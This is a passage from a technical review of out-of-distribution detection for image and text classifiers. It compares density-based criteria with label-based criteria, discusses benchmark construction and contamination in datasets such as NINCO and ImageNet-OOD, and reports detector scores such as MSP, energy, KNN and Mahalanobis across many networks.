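| CovariateFlow, combined score | 74.9% | 72.3% |

Likelihood was very sensitive to noise but scored blurred images as highly probable, while typicality detected blur but missed noise. The combined score did better than either, but even at best it ranked about a quarter of pairs wrongly.

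### Small errors with large effects

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the reversed ranking to the models estimating density badly in regions where the training distribution has none. An error too small to affect generation can still reverse the ranking, so a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 can misrank house numbers even though it never seems to generate them.

Suppose the true distribution is spread evenly over a million real images and gives zero probability to 10,000 impossible ones. A model that moves 1% of the probability to the impossible images assigns each of them 10^−6 and each real image 0.99 × 10^−6, so every impossible image is more probable under the model than every real one. Still, 99% of the model's samples are real images, and the average log-likelihood of real images falls only from −13.816 to −13.826. If there are only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01% of the probability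 is enough to make each of them more probable than any real image.

This could apply to house numbers if they occupy a much smaller region than CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues find that plausible because there are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface. They also found that training can lower the density a model assigns to selected OOD images while keeping ID likelihoods high, so existing types of model can represent a better solution than ordinary training finds.

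On this account, typicality tests work because they correct a known error in the model. If a model tends to give OOD images excessively high likelihoods, rejecting images with high likelihoods will catch many of them, whether or not the typical set is the right definition of ID.

### Better models that detect worse

If poor estimates were the only problem, we might expect better density models to be better detectors. Li and colleagues tested this with a Gaussian mixture, a density that is a sum of bell curves. They fitted one bell curve per class to the features of a classifier trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The OOD images came from classes outside those 1,000, so the experiment tested semantic shift.

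They then degraded the mixture by gradually replacing the measured shape of the bell curves with a simple round one. The likelihood of ID images fell, but the AUROC rose throughout. In a second experiment, they trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, higher likelihood made detection worse.

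Held-out likelihood is therefore a poor guide for choosing a detector, but the experiments do not show that the true density would fail. Likelihood on held-out faces measures a model's accuracy on faces, which can improve while the model's densities for animals and vehicles become less accurate. In the example with a million images, an error of 0.01 in average log-likelihood was enough to reverse the whole ranking.

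### Diffusion-based detectors

Diffusion models generate much better images than the early flows, but Li and colleagues found similar failures. They used the denoising loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet as an OOD score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The model often accurately restored noisy texture images it had never trained on, so its loss gave little sign that they were unfamiliar.

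Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* by replacing the single loss with many measurements. Their detector, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels, removes it with a diffusion model, and compares the results by pixel error, perceptual similarity, texture and other measures. A second algorithm, fitted only to ID images, then checks whether the pattern of measurements is unusual. DISC requires more computation than detectors that need one pass through a network.

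With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DISC averaged an AUROC of 82.6%, against 75.3% for an older diffusion-based detector and 84.2% for the best classifier-based detector. With ImageNet as ID data, it averaged 74.0%, against 65.3% for the best classifier-based detector. These averages mix covariate and semantic shift. The OOD sets for CIFAR-10 included butterflies and handwritten digits, but also CIFAR-10 photographs that had been flipped left to right, had a fifth of their pixels blacked out, or had been changed slightly to fool a classifier. A flipped photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so a detector that treats it as ID scores lower on this test even though a user might prefer that detector.

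### Whether the definition or the estimate is at fault

If images of house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, their true density is zero and a perfect density model would achieve an AUROC of 100%. Zhang and colleagues assume this and therefore attribute the failures entirely to errors in the density estimates, but nobody can test the assumption.

The density criterion can be tested on ID data whose density is known. To create such data, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and drew 40,000 images from it. They then trained a second Glow on those images. In separating the images from celebrity faces, the true density had an AUROC of 96%, while the second model's less accurate density had 98%. The first Glow gives every face a positive density, so the two distributions overlap and the correct density need not be the best score, though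 it still detected most of the faces.

Li and colleagues describe a clearer problem with the definition itself. Suppose half of the training images show dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, divided equally among 10. A model that learns these frequencies correctly gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A threshold on that probability would reject every dog before any cat, even if the user only wanted to exclude other animals. The support definition avoids this mistake only if the support is known. Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of each image, here just "dog" or "cat". Choosing that description requires deciding which differences should count as OOD, which can't be determined from the training density.

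## The label criterion: inputs from classes absent in training

The label criterion settles which differences count by using the classes in the training labels. If $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of training classes and $y$ is the true class of an input $x$, then

$$x \text{ is OOD} \iff y \notin \mathcal{Y}$$

For the classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, every photograph of a dog is then ID, however rare the breed or strange the picture.

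### From a different distribution to a new class

The 2016 tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel did not require OOD inputs to come from new classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with reusing existing datasets as OOD data, at a time when tests of anomaly detection often relied on poor or proprietary data. Their results for MSP include:

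| Training data | OOD data | New classes? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | Yes | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | Yes | 85% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | Yes | 75% |
| Film reviews from IMDB | Product reviews | No | 95% |
| Film reviews from IMDB | Snippets by professional film critics | No | 94% |

The model in the last two rows labelled reviews as positive or negative, and these labels also apply to the product reviews and the critics' snippets. Under the label criterion, these texts are ID and a detector should accept them, so the high AUROCs would count against MSP.

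Yang and colleagues write in their survey that, for most machine-learning tasks, "distribution" should refer to the distribution of labels, so OOD inputs must belong to classes absent from the training data. This fits their description of OOD inputs as ones to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", since a classifier with only the labels cat, dog and truck cannot classify a fox correctly. They make exceptions for medical imaging, privacy-sensitive systems and game-playing programs built for a single environment, which should refuse any input that deviates from training.

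The label criterion also makes testing convenient. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) points out that an image's ID or OOD status depends only on its class and the training classes, so it is the same for every model. One set of test images can therefore serve many classifiers, and existing datasets supply the labels. Finding new classes is also useful in itself, for example in systems that collect unfamiliar objects to learn them later.

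Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. They measure probability over pairs of an input and its label. A fox photograph might closely resemble a training photograph of a dog, but no training pair has the label "fox", so the pair lies outside the training distribution's support. The labels therefore give the support a known boundary, which the density criterion lacked.

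Read literally, this definition also makes a sketch of a dog OOD if the training distribution contains only photographs, because a sketch labeled "dog" never occurs in it. In practice, the benchmark applies the simpler rule about classes and counts such images as ID because their labels appear in training.

### Building a test set

The CIFAR-10 test in OpenOOD v1.5 shows the usual procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and keep 9,000 of its test images as ID data.
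2. Choose other datasets as OOD data, here CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects), handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
3. Remove images whose content overlaps with the ID classes. This eliminated 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes.
4. Set aside 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for adjusting the detectors, so that nobody tunes a detector on the classes used to test it.
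5. Score all the test images and compute AUROC or FPR95.

Researchers usually divide OOD data into near-OOD and far-OOD classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, relate the difficulty of a test to how close the new classes are in meaning to the training classes. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which includes mammals and vehicles, the cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 are near-OOD, while house numbers are far-OOD. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) instead defined near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, and far-OOD data as having an obvious covariate shift as well.

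Neither rule worked well for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to say what is far in meaning from its 1,000 diverse classes. The second version of the benchmark therefore grouped OOD datasets by how well existing detectors handled them, so it is unsurprising that far-OOD scores on ImageNet are higher.

The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD data. KNN measures how close an image's features are to those of training images, and ASH removes some of the network's activations before computing a score.

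| ID dataset | MSP, near / far | KNN, near / far | ASH, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 90.6% / 93.0% | 75.3% / 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 78.2% / 80.6% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% / 85.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

No detector is best in every setting. ASH performs far worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data, MSP detects far-OOD images less well than near-OOD ones, so the terms "near" and "far" do not reliably predict how hard images are to detect.

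Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that near-OOD and far-OOD are not well defined without a measure of nearness that is independent of the model. They propose calling images near-OOD if they look like ID images but differ in meaning, and far-OOD if they differ in both appearance and meaning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts subsets of ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, into several levels of shift in appearance and in meaning. For most detectors, AUROC increased by nearly 40% between the smallest and the largest shift in meaning. A detector's score on new classes therefore depends heavily on which classes the tester chooses, just as the best density-based test depended on the assumed OOD distribution.

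### Full-spectrum evaluation

The standard test leaves out images that differ from the training data only by a covariate shift, such as a blurred photo of a cat when cats are a training class. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that researchers either left such images out or counted them as OOD. Yang et al. considered this contrary to machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training distribution. Full-spectrum evaluation adds these images to the ID side of the test and leaves the OOD side unchanged, so a detector trained on cats but not foxes has to accept the blurred cat and still reject a fox.

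For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 adds three collections of images from known classes. It includes a sample of 10,000 artificially corrupted images from ImageNet-C, covering 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains images in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a new sample of photographs that differs slightly from the original.

Scores are considerably lower in the full-spectrum test than in the standard test. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) lists results from the OpenOOD leaderboard in which MSP's average AUROC on ImageNet-1K falls from 80.6% to 66.6%. On a 200-class subset, it falls from 86.7% to 60.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

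When the added images are included, the classifier's accuracy on ID images also drops, from 76.2% to 54.4%. A detector that accepts every ID image, as the label criterion requires, therefore passes on a wrong label almost half the time. Critics of the criterion see this as a reason to judge detectors by the classifier's errors instead.

### Known objects in supposedly OOD images

Comparing class names to remove overlaps between the training and OOD datasets misses many ID images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background.

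| OOD dataset | Share of images that were ID |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (ImageNet-21K classes close to ID classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the classes overlapped, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the class was new but the picture included a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife or a zebra among the striped textures.

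Test images that contain objects from both absent classes and training classes penalise good classifiers. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges, which are a class, in the background. A strong classifier recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker classifier mistook the flying fox for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

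These ID images also prevent even a perfect detector from getting a good score. At the usual threshold, a perfect detector accepts 95% of ID images. If 57% of the "OOD" images in Species are really ID, it will also accept about 54% of that dataset (0.57 × 0.95), and its FPR95 will be 54% instead of zero. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of MSP fell by 25.6 percentage points. The FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for each class, fell by 33.2 points. The ID images had therefore also obscured part of the difference between the two detectors.

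Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image by hand and discarded any that showed even part of an ID object or that they were unsure about. Their best detector, a Mahalanobis score on a large pretrained network, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labeled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it mislabeled as bagels. Another classifier with "fur seal" among its classes identified 92% of the seals correctly, so the photographs contained enough information to tell the animals apart.

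Under the label criterion, any image that shows no object is also OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, which a faulty camera might produce. On one widely used network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them as in-distribution, while MSP accepted none.

### Benchmark scores as of 2025

The following AUROCs for ImageNet-1K come from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' July 2025 comparison. Like ASH, SCALE and CombOOD are applied to an already trained classifier. COOkeD averages the predictions of an ordinary classifier, CLIP (a model trained on pairs of images and text), and a small classifier that uses CLIP's features.

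| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Average | Full-spectrum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 80.6% | 66.6% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 87.0% | 73.6% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 76.8% |
| CombOOD | 95.2% | 90.2% | 92.7% | not listed |
| COOkeD | 81.7% | 95.2% | 88.5% | 75.4% |

The near-OOD scores warrant caution because the benchmark averages results on NINCO and SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found many ID images in SSB-hard. A detector that ranks images only by whether they show an ID object would rank the 58.4% of SSB-hard images that are really OOD below every ID image, but would do no better than chance on the other 41.6%. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would be 0.584 + 0.416/2, or about 79%. Even with a perfect score on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be only about 90%.

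CombOOD's 95.2% is above that limit. The OpenOOD copy of SSB-hard may contain fewer ID images, since it has 980 classes rather than the 1,000 that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe. If it doesn't, the detector must be using some difference between the two collections other than the presence of an ID object. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could not test CombOOD on further datasets because of problems with its implementation.

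COOkeD uses CLIP, whose training data may well include the OOD classes, so it is unclear what "absent in training" means here. In the benchmark, a class is OOD if it is missing from the list of classes that the classifier has to choose from. Bitterwolf and colleagues studied a related problem in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains some of NINCO's classes. This pretraining generally improved detection, but they saw no substantial extra benefit for the NINCO classes that ImageNet-21K contains.

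### How broad a class is

Careful inspection cannot settle every case, because the boundary of a class may be unclear. Bitterwolf and colleagues had to exclude Sumatran orangutans from NINCO because one name of ImageNet's orangutan class is the scientific name of the Bornean species, while its other names fit both species. They counted northern elephant seals as OOD because elephant seals, unlike sea lions, have no external ears. CIFAR makes such decisions harder still. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, consider it poorly suited to defining semantic shift because it has no explicit taxonomy.

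Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that whether a shift is semantic or covariate can depend on how broadly the classes are described. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, dog and vehicle, and receives a picture of a cat. The image is OOD because "cat" is not one of the classes, which makes the shift semantic. But the classifier may have learned to tell dogs from vehicles by telling animals from vehicles. For an animal detector, the cat belongs to a familiar class and only its appearance is unusual, so the shift is covariate.

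How broad a class is depends on the other training classes, and this affects whether the fox from the earlier example is OOD. The classifier of cats, dogs and trucks needs to separate dogs only from cats and trucks, and "any dog-like animal" would do that as well as "dog". Under that broader definition, the fox is ID. If the training set had included wolves as a separate class, the dog class could not be so broad, and the fox would more clearly be OOD.

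ImageNet-OOD, the test set that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built, avoids such cases. They started from ImageNet-21K so that the OOD images would come from the same collection process as the ID images, then removed doubtful classes in stages:

- They removed the ID classes and every broader or narrower class in WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels.
- They removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. It does not place cattle under herbivores, for instance.
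- They broadened each ID class as far as it could go without merging with another ID class, and removed whatever then fell inside it.
- They inspected the remaining classes by hand for about 20 hours and removed those that look like ID classes in photographs, such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins.

After a final review for mislabelled images, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained. Because of the strict selection, ImageNet-OOD does not cover unfamiliar animals, a common case in practice. NINCO, which takes more than half its classes from the Species dataset, covers them better.

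### New classes or new styles?

ImageNet-OOD makes it possible to test whether detectors respond to new classes or to differences in appearance. The AUROCs in the table are averages over 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Each column names the in-distribution dataset first. Max-Logit scores an input by its largest logit, and ViM combines logits with features.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
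|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B (a version of ASH) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

OpenImage-O has new classes but also comes from a different source than ImageNet. ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, which has the same source as ImageNet. No detector beat MSP by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. The last column compares sketches of known classes with photographs of new ones. All its scores are below 50%, so the detectors more often treated the sketch as the OOD image, and the newer methods did so more than MSP.

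The new classes in ImageNet-OOD might simply be closer to ImageNet than the sketches are. To check this, the researchers used a separately trained network to measure each image's distance from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. They then compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles. At similar distances, ViM and two other recent detectors still flagged images in new styles more readily than images of new classes.

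For example, ViM scored a photograph of an ostrich as more in-distribution than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in slightly, the classifier was still 98% confident that the photograph showed an ostrich, but ViM scored it as more in-distribution than only 62% of those images.

Some of this sensitivity exists even without training. The researchers ran the detectors on five networks with random weights, which had never learned any classes and should therefore perform at chance (50%). The detectors performed at chance on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently rated blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

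The large gains in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* show that most detectors still respond strongly to new classes that are distant enough from the training classes. But a high AUROC on a dataset from another source can't establish how much of the detection is due to the new classes, the only thing that matters under the label criterion.

### A person applying the criterion

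Fort and colleagues measured how well a person could do on a near-OOD test. One of them looked at groups of 20 images drawn at random from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and clicked on those that seemed to belong to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The tester was given only the class names, with no training images. Over three sessions and 3,780 images, the tester's AUROC was 95.90%.

A click is a yes-or-no answer, so this AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images that the tester selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images that the tester left alone. It corresponds to about one error in 24 images. The best network in the study, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, achieved 98.52%, but it gave each image a graded score, which usually produces a higher AUROC than yes-or-no answers do. One author's results are also weak evidence about people in general, and Fort and colleagues do not present them as the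 best a person could achieve.

The result suggests that people can apply the label criterion fairly well from class names alone, even to images only 32 pixels wide. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. When Fort and colleagues examined their networks' mistakes, they found CIFAR-10 images of a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer and a tractor labelled as a truck. The classes also overlap. CIFAR-10 has trucks and CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks, so a person who classifies a pickup truck as a truck is marked wrong despite using the word correctly. A network trained on CIFAR-10 can learn from the images which vehicles are labelled as trucks in that dataset, whereas the human tester had only the class names.

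## What detectors built from a classifier measure

Most of the detectors tested under the label criterion reuse an ordinary classifier, which learned only to tell the training classes apart. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer converts the features into logits. Some detectors compute their score from the logits, some from the features and a few from both.

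### Scores from the outputs

Unlike MSP, entropy takes the probabilities of all the classes into account:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i S_i(x) \log S_i(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal probability, so a detector treats high entropy as a sign that an input is OOD. For the earlier image with logits 4, 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.44, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

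*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a score that skips the softmax:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp(f_i(x))$$

Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Logits tend to be larger for ID inputs, so low energy indicates an ID input. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 10, 8 and 6, and therefore the same MSP and entropy, but the energies are −4.14 and −10.14. In one of the paper's examples, an ID image and an image of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

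### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much features normally vary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, set out the calculation. The training images supply an average feature list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their class averages. For an image with features $\phi(x)$, the distance is

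$$d(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from the class average by 2 has a distance of 2²/4 = 1 if the difference is in the first feature, and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it is in the second. The formula models each class as a bell curve of the same shape, so it applies the density criterion to features instead of pixels.

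The nearest-neighbour score, KNN, doesn't require the features to follow a distribution of any particular shape. It rescales each feature list to length 1, giving $z(x)$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, $\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$.

Li and colleagues argue that neither output scores nor feature scores measure whether an image belongs to a new class. Output scores indicate whether the classifier is unsure which training class to choose, and feature scores indicate whether the image's features are unusual. A classifier that wasn't trained on foxes can confidently label a photograph of a fox "dog", and the photograph can have ordinary features, so neither score would show that the class is new.

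### Features that do not separate the new class

To demonstrate the problem, Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified them with 95% accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs, the OOD class, with an AUROC of only 53.7%. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart.

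They then estimated how well any score computed from the features could perform. Their "oracle" is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, which ordinary detectors are not. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as error that no feature-based detector can remove. The oracle only approximates this limit, since a curved boundary might separate the same features better than a flat one.

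With ImageNet-1K as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, this error fell very slowly as networks grew. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, a classifier that had seen examples of the OOD images still ranked more than 5% of pairs wrongly.

Actual detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to find the directions in feature space that best separated them from ID images. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to these directions raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice of features depends on the OOD data, since the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist photographs harder to detect.

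### Uncertainty about the label

Output scores are also a problem because a classifier's uncertainty can be justified even for an ID image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it. These photographs are ID under the label criterion, but the classifier spreads its probability over several labels. When Li and colleagues compared only these multi-label images with ImageNet-OOD, output scores had AUROCs of about 60%.

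Detectors built from a classifier can also accept OOD inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for entropy, energy and the largest logit. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 83% of the images with the smallest ResNet and 56% with the largest DINOv2 network.

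One of the language tests is less persuasive. A detector built from a classifier that labels sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral accepted about 95% of the pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the detector was right to accept them under the label criterion.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how far detectors confuse new classes with ordinary mistakes. It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. GRAM uses statistics of features from several layers.

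| Detector | Correctly classified ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correctly classified vs misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP separates correct from incorrect predictions well, but it often fails to distinguish misclassified ID images from OOD ones. GRAM's score hardly depends on whether the classifier is right, as the label criterion requires.

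### Ensembles, an "unseen" class and outlier exposure

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and a detector can use their disagreement as a score. Disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate, but new classes remain just as possible. A model trained on unlimited photographs of cats, dogs and trucks could have no uncertainty left about how to separate them and still have no label for a fox.

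They illustrated this with a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a range of plausible weights instead of one set. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of an ordinary model. The experiment varied only the final layer, so it is weaker evidence against full ensembles. Separately trained networks could agree on every in-distribution image and still disagree about foxes, because the training data do not determine how a network treats images unlike those it was trained on.

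Another option is to add an "unseen" class to the classifier and train it on examples of OOD images. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. The network detected bottles and cans as unseen, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure keeps the original classes but trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. It minimises

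$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) analyses a variant that trains the energy score to be low on ID data and high on outliers. It proves that the ideal result is equivalent to a two-way classifier that separates the ID data from the outliers. Such training does produce a score for whether an input comes from a different distribution, but only relative to the outliers someone chose.

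In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of images from most datasets with new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's classification accuracy by over 10% on images with covariate shift, such as corrupted photographs and familiar objects from other datasets.

### When a detector can be learned from ID data

Learning theorists ask whether any algorithm trained only on ID examples can approach the lowest possible error. This error is above zero whenever the ID and OOD distributions overlap. If half of all inputs are ID and come from N(0, 1), and the other half are OOD and come from N(2, 1), the best rule rejects everything above 1. It is wrong 15.9% of the time, even though it is chosen with knowledge of both distributions.

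*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that overlap between the ID and OOD distributions can also prevent an algorithm from learning the best available rule, because the ID examples contain no information about the OOD distribution. A classifier can create overlap in its features even when the images themselves are distinguishable. People can tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave both nearly the same features.

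Garov and Chaudhuri show that removing the overlap is not enough to make learning possible. After any finite number of ID examples, many different ID and OOD distributions remain possible, and no single rule works for all of them. They then ask which further assumptions make two kinds of learning possible. In uniform learning, one sample size is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually finds a good rule, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

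| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of more than a known distance between ID and OOD inputs | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A sufficiently smooth ID or OOD density | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| A convex ID region (no holes or dents), in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
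| A convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Possible | Impossible |

If a gap separates ID from OOD inputs, so that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every possible ID input, a detector can simply accept any input within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. If the ID region has a known maximum size, a fixed number of examples can cover nearly all of it.

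This rule is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theory gives some support to KNN when new classes lie far from known ones in feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like this one.

### Which scores work with which models

A score that doesn't measure class membership directly can still be useful if new classes usually produce uncertain predictions or unusual features. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared detectors fitted only to ID data with a classifier that had seen labelled OOD examples. When the inputs were very different, as with CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, the best detector's AUROC was only 0.1 points lower than the classifier's. When the classes were similar, the gap was 2 to 10 points on most tests, but it was 28.7 points when the new class was newsgroup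 posts about Mac hardware.

The choice of network also makes a large difference. Müller and Hein tested 16 scores on 44 ImageNet networks. The table shows FPR95 averaged over five OOD collections, and its last four columns show individual networks. Mahalanobis++ is Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis score.

| Score | All 44 networks | ResNet-50 (contrastive training) | SwinV2-B | ViT-B (AugReg training) | EVA02-L |
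|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 54.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 27.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 22.6% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 40.6% | 77.0% | 94.9% | 91.0% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 95.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 19.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 44.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.7% |

ASH has the lowest FPR95 in the table on one network and accepts most OOD images on the others. The ordinary Mahalanobis score also varies across networks, from excellent to useless. Müller and Hein trace much of this variation to the length of the feature lists (their distance from zero). In some networks, length varies widely between and within classes, so one bell-curve shape does not fit them all. Images with short feature lists then get small Mahalanobis distances whether they are ID or OOD. Plain black or grey images have short feature lists, which explains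 why the Mahalanobis detector accepted them in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests.

Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the distance. This improved the score on all but three of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers trained with the AugReg recipe, and their features already fitted the bell-curve assumption well.

A more accurate classifier does not always make a better detector. Krumpl and colleagues found that average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy reached by the original ResNet-50 training method, then declined slightly. Particular pairings of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone. Tests on a single standard network can therefore favour detectors that suit its features but do poorly with other networks.

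Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to predict suitable detectors without OOD data. They measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and used this to recommend about eight of 22 detectors. When they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, the gap between the best detector on the list and the best available was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. This comparison assumes the user can pick the best detector from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, a random list of the same size did about as well.

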